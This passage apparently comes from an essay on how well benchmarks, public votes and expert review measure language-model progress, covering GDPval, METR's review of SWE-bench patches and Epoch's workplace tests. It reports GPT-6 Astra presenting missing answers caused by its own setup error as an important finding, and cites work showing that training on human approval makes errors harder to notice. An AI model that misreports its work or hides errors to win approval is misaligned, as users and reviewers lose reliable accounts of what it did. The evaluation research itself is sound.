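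The voters also underestimated the better model's lead over Llama 2. The win rate from their votes corresponds to a lead of about 250 rating points, while the win rates from the students' votes correspond to about 330 and 370. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the extra disagreement to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

Public voting could just as easily overstate progress if developers learn to make errors less noticeable. Wen and colleagues showed that training a model on human approval can make its errors harder to notice without making its answers more accurate. Developers can exploit a score by choosing the highest-scoring of several versions, and it makes little difference whether a program or a crowd produces the score. They can raise a BLEU score by increasing overlap with a reference text, and they can win public votes by appealing to people's tastes and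 exploiting their limited attention.

Catering to voters' taste often improves answers, since a clear layout helps people who prefer it. Votes become misleading when the answer readers like is not the one they need. Someone asking about a medicine's dose, for example, may vote for the clearer of two answers without checking which dose is correct.

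## Experts and users on real tasks

A person who already knows the correct dose of a medicine is less likely to vote for a wrong answer because it reads well. Experts often have that kind of knowledge, as the comparisons of expert and lay raters suggested. They can also judge whether an output is good enough for someone who needs it, which a preference vote doesn't measure.

### Experts who wrote their own questions

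For their paper in the ACL 2023 theme session, Peskoff and Stewart asked ten experts, in fields from toxicology to ballroom dance, to write ten questions each about their subject, half of them common and half specialised. The experts then rated the answers of the chatbots ChatGPT and YouChat on scales from 1 to 5. Newer models replaced both long ago, so the scores don't show how well current systems perform.

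| Quality | Ratings of the 200 answers |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Average of 4.5 |
| Conciseness | Average of 4.2 |
| Accuracy | 4 or 5 for 111 answers, 3 for 51, and 1 or 2 for 38 |
| Sourcing | Lowest score for 170 answers |

Nearly all the answers were coherent, but only 56% got one of the top two scores for accuracy. An evaluation of writing quality alone would therefore have found little wrong with these systems, and a reader without the expert's knowledge could not have used coherence to tell the good answers from the bad. This supports the first premise of the reality-check argument. The same problem applies to any measure of fluency, whether a program or a person does the scoring.

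The accuracy scores also have problems. The opera expert asked whether Maria Callas, who was born in New York, was American. ChatGPT's answer began with "No" and got a 1, but YouChat answered "Yes" and got only a 2. The neuroscientist gave full marks for accuracy to an answer that cited a journal article neither she nor the researchers could find. Peskoff and Stewart recruited the experts through personal contacts and let them interpret each scale for themselves. They urge caution about the averages.

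The experts' recommendations also depended on the intended use. Seven of the ten would recommend the chatbots for general questions about their field, and six would recommend Wikipedia. For professional work, three would recommend ChatGPT and none would recommend YouChat. A single quality score can't reflect this difference between uses.

### Applications tested without their surroundings

*Mind the Gap between the Application Track and the Real World* (Ganesh, Cao and colleagues, 2023), another paper from the theme session, examined whether papers in the applications tracks of two 2020 conferences tested their systems under the conditions of their intended use. Of 115 papers, 15 proposed a new task. Three of the researchers read these and judged seven evaluations realistic and seven unrealistic, and were undecided about one. Four papers dealt with only part of the application they described,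 and only one of them mentioned the missing parts.

Fifteen papers are too few to give a firm rate for the field. The readers disagreed fairly often about whether an evaluation was realistic (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.44). The standard was also modest, since a paper could meet it by using realistic data without involving any users.

Ganesh and colleagues then measured how much an unrealistic test can hide. They trained a program to classify what pupils said in science lessons, for example as a response to another pupil. In a real classroom, the program would have to work from speech-recognition output, but it was trained on careful human transcripts.

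| Source of the transcript | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Human transcribers | 0.69 |
| OpenAI's Whisper | 0.60 |
| Google's speech recognition | 0.54 |
| Random guessing, for comparison | About 0.31 |

The program generated no text, so this is only indirect evidence about writing systems. The researchers also kept the labels that people had assigned to the original words, even where the software had garbled those words, and didn't retrain the program on garbled text. But F1 measured what it was meant to measure, on input that no classroom could provide, so the loss was not due to a bad metric. Tests of translation metrics on later tasks showed a related problem, in which a good score at one step did not guarantee success at the next.

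### Professional work compared blind

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,320 tasks based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations. The occupations come from the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. Each task asks for a finished product, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck, and often includes reference files. The average task would take a professional about seven hours.

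OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and used them for its main comparison. Other experts in the same occupation read each request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a professional. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts judged each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. But the nine judgements of each task are not independent, so the margin of error could be anywhere from about 2 to 7 points.

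Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models. The experts judged 47.6% of its products to be as good as the professional's or better. This figure counts every tie in the model's favour, so parity would be above 50%. For example, if two equally good workers tied in 20% of comparisons, each would equal or beat the other 60% of the time.

The comparison was also less blind than intended. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but did not change the contents, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Two experts agreed on 71% of judgements. An automatic grader agreed with the experts on 66%, which is close to the human figure. As with other LLM judges, though, this agreement doesn't show that the grader is right when the experts are wrong.

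Appearance affected the result. Claude Opus 4.1 was strongest on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was strongest on following instructions and calculating correctly. An accountant might reasonably prefer GPT-5, even though it came second. But formatting is part of the job when the product is a slide deck, so the experts weren't necessarily distracted by style.

Some of GPT-5's faults came from how the researchers had instructed it. When they told it to check its work and view its files as images, a printing fault that had affected more than half of its PDFs disappeared. The share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The model had not changed, so a low score on such a test partly reflects instructions that a user could improve.

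GDPval also favours models by including all the necessary background in the request, while at work people often have to find out what a client wants. It excludes tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, private data or talking to colleagues. Models performed worse when the researchers gave them less context. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* describes a test called APEX-Agents that makes the relevant information harder to find. It gives models tasks from banking, consulting and law along with many files and applications they don't need.

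### Later scores on public and private tasks

Models have since scored much higher on the public GDPval tasks. Mercor, a company that supplies expert-made data to AI developers, lists these scores beside the models' scores on a set of similar tasks that it has not published.

| Model | Public tasks | Held-out tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
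| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

The model with the lowest public score had the highest held-out score. Mercor's tasks may be harder, which would explain why every model did worse, but would explain less well why the drops range from 13 to 27 points. Some developers may also have tuned their models to tasks like the public ones, which would bias the public scores in the same way that selection by score does. Having professionals do both sets of tasks and compare them would help to separate these explanations.

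Even the held-out scores are higher than the 47.6% that Claude Opus 4.1 got in the original study. The gap doesn't measure the size of the improvement, because the tasks are different and the grading may be too.

Freelance work offers a clearer comparison over time. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare a model's work with the paid freelancer's, and the score is the share of projects in which the model's work is at least as good. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the set has 240 projects worth an average of $600 each. The best model met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index began, and Fable 5 met it on 16.1% eight months later.

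People judged these results, so the sixfold rise is good evidence of real progress, though a model can improve that much and still fail five projects out of six. Scores on GDPval are much higher, probably in large part because its tasks are different: the freelance projects include more design, video and three-dimensional modelling. A claim that models "match professionals" should therefore specify the kind of work.

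### Code that passes its tests

Automatic evaluation seems hard to dispute in programming, because researchers can run the code. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems that users reported in open-source software. For each problem, a model writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), and automated tests check whether it works. In a real project, the patch would also need approval from a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to merge into the main version.

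METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares passing a benchmark's tests with being accepted by a project's maintainers. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 problems, written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. Without knowing who or what had written each patch, the maintainers accepted it or asked for changes, and gave their main reason.

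Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and they accepted 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model that solved 34% of the problems to the maintainers' satisfaction would get an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted rates were still, on average, 24 percentage points lower than the models' pass rates on the tests. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

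The adjustment is imprecise because it relies on only 47 human patches. The 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so an acceptance rate of 34% could be anything from 42% to 62% after adjustment. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old patches. If that made them more likely to approve, the true rate for human patches is below 68%, and the models did better by comparison than METR estimates. Without any adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

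Some rejected patches did not fix the reported problem, or broke something else. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, faults that the tests could not detect. METR told the maintainers not to penalise patches for lacking new tests, which a real project might have required. It also allowed the models only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after comments. The models might have fixed many of these faults if they had seen the maintainers' objections, so the finding applies to first drafts and not to the limit of the models' ability.

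There is strong evidence that the tests exaggerated the level that models had reached, but only weak evidence that they exaggerated progress, as the third premise of the reality-check argument requires. If the tests overstated every model's level by the same number of points, the measured gains would still be accurate. METR estimated that the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so chance could explain the difference. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the estimate fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

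Acceptance rates can also hide an improvement. The share of problems with an acceptable patch barely changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but for many problems the patch went from failing the tests to working correctly in a poor style. Both kinds of patch count as failures, although a maintainer who had to finish the job would probably notice the difference.

Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that programmers wrote such tests to check one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that also works. METR found this for only one of the 27 problems on which maintainers reviewed failed patches, but with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as about 19%. An earlier METR comparison covered 18 harder tasks and one model and used METR's own staff as reviewers, so its results aren't directly comparable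 with the maintainers'.

### Work that an employer would accept

The models in METR's study are no longer current, but Epoch AI has tested newer ones on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round, in which six models tried 11 tasks that Epoch's staff might do, such as designing a chart, writing a short research article or planning an experiment. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, one attempt and no human help.

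In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that researchers scored the models' work against the requirements they would apply to an employee's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

One failure shows why expert review matters. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who checked only the prose and the arithmetic could easily have accepted that claim.

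A score of 65% does not mean models can do 65% of the job. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 85% | 20% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real requirements are not independent or equally hard, but the table shows how the two ways of reporting a result can mislead in opposite directions. The average score makes a model at 65% look more useful than it is to an employer who wants finished work. The share of finished tasks barely moves as the model improves from 65% to 85%, then rises quickly, so someone who watched only that share would miss the early progress.

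Epoch's choice of tasks has a similar effect. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates its chart-making. Removing tasks that models can do keeps a test difficult but removes the clearest successes from the average.

The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a new round with six models. The two in the title had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general ability, which combines many benchmarks. None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee. The best benchmark scores available in November 2026 therefore did not predict acceptable work at this one organisation.

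That test of the reality-check argument is useful but narrow, covering a handful of tasks at a research group whose standards may be unusually high or particular. People might not meet every requirement on a first attempt either, since METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted. The models also worked alone, whereas an employee might save a good deal of time by starting from a product that meets two thirds of the requirements.

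### From a usable draft to time saved

The time a draft saves depends on more than its quality. In a 2025 randomised trial, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. This surprised METR and other experts, partly because the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems without help. METR now finds the slowdown slightly less surprising because maintainers have rejected so many of the patches that pass the benchmark's tests.

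A simple calculation shows how a fairly capable model could slow someone down. Suppose a developer spends 25 minutes instructing a model and checking its patch, and writes the code by hand if the patch is unusable. The expected time is

time with AI = 25 + (1 − p) × time by hand

where p is the chance that the patch is usable. If 60% of patches pass the tests but only half of those are acceptable, the developer may expect p to be 60% when it is really 30%.

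| Time by hand | Time with AI if 60% are usable | Time with AI if 30% are usable |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 37 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 49 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 180 minutes | 97 minutes | 151 minutes |

For the one-hour job, the developer expects to save 11 minutes but loses 7. The first row could describe someone who knows the code well, and the last a newcomer. The expert loses time even with the better patches, while the newcomer saves time even with the worse ones. A real newcomer, though, would probably also take longer to check a patch and miss more faults. A slowdown among skilled developers is therefore poor evidence about the quality of the patches themselves or about what other users would gain.

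Patwardhan and colleagues used similar reasoning to estimate savings on GDPval tasks. In their scenario, an expert asks the model to do a task, reviews the result, tries again if necessary, and does the task personally if no result is good enough. They found that this could save time and money. But they calculated the savings without timing people who worked this way, and METR's trial suggests that measured savings could be different.

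### More code, more releases, more users

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a firm that had told its staff to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

The stable share of reversals suggests that the extra changes were not conspicuously bad. This is a low standard, though, because a firm can keep a clumsy or verbose change that METR's maintainers would have sent back. Reviewers with twice as many changes to read may also notice fewer faults. The doubling itself is harder to interpret. Developers who must submit twice as many changes can work faster, but they can also divide the same work into smaller pieces, so Goodhart's law applies to a count of code changes as much as to BLEU. The order to double output may also have increased developers'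 effort, not just their use of AI.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared several stages of software development. As MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, they found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

The two figures could both be correct even if every line of code were as good as before. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and planning, review and testing take the rest. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast (a 180% rise) and the other steps take as long as they did, the total time falls by 23%, so the team can release 30% more software. Worse code could produce the same pattern by creating extra work for reviewers, so a study would have to measure code quality separately to find out which had happened.

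Downloads depend on demand too. If developers release 30% more programs for the same number of users, each program may attract fewer people, however well it works. A new program may also greatly benefit ten employees in one office without noticeably changing total downloads.

These findings partly support the reality-check argument, because anyone who measured progress by coding activity would have overestimated the increase in finished software by a factor of up to about six. The gain was still real, and 30% more releases is a large effect for a tool to have on an industry's output. The two figures differ partly because of reviews, schedules and customers, whose effects no rating of the code could capture.

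This kind of evidence is easiest to collect for software, because programmers' tools record each change, reversal and release. A hospital that gives patients machine-written leaflets has no such record of who understood them, so researchers would have to follow up with the patients.
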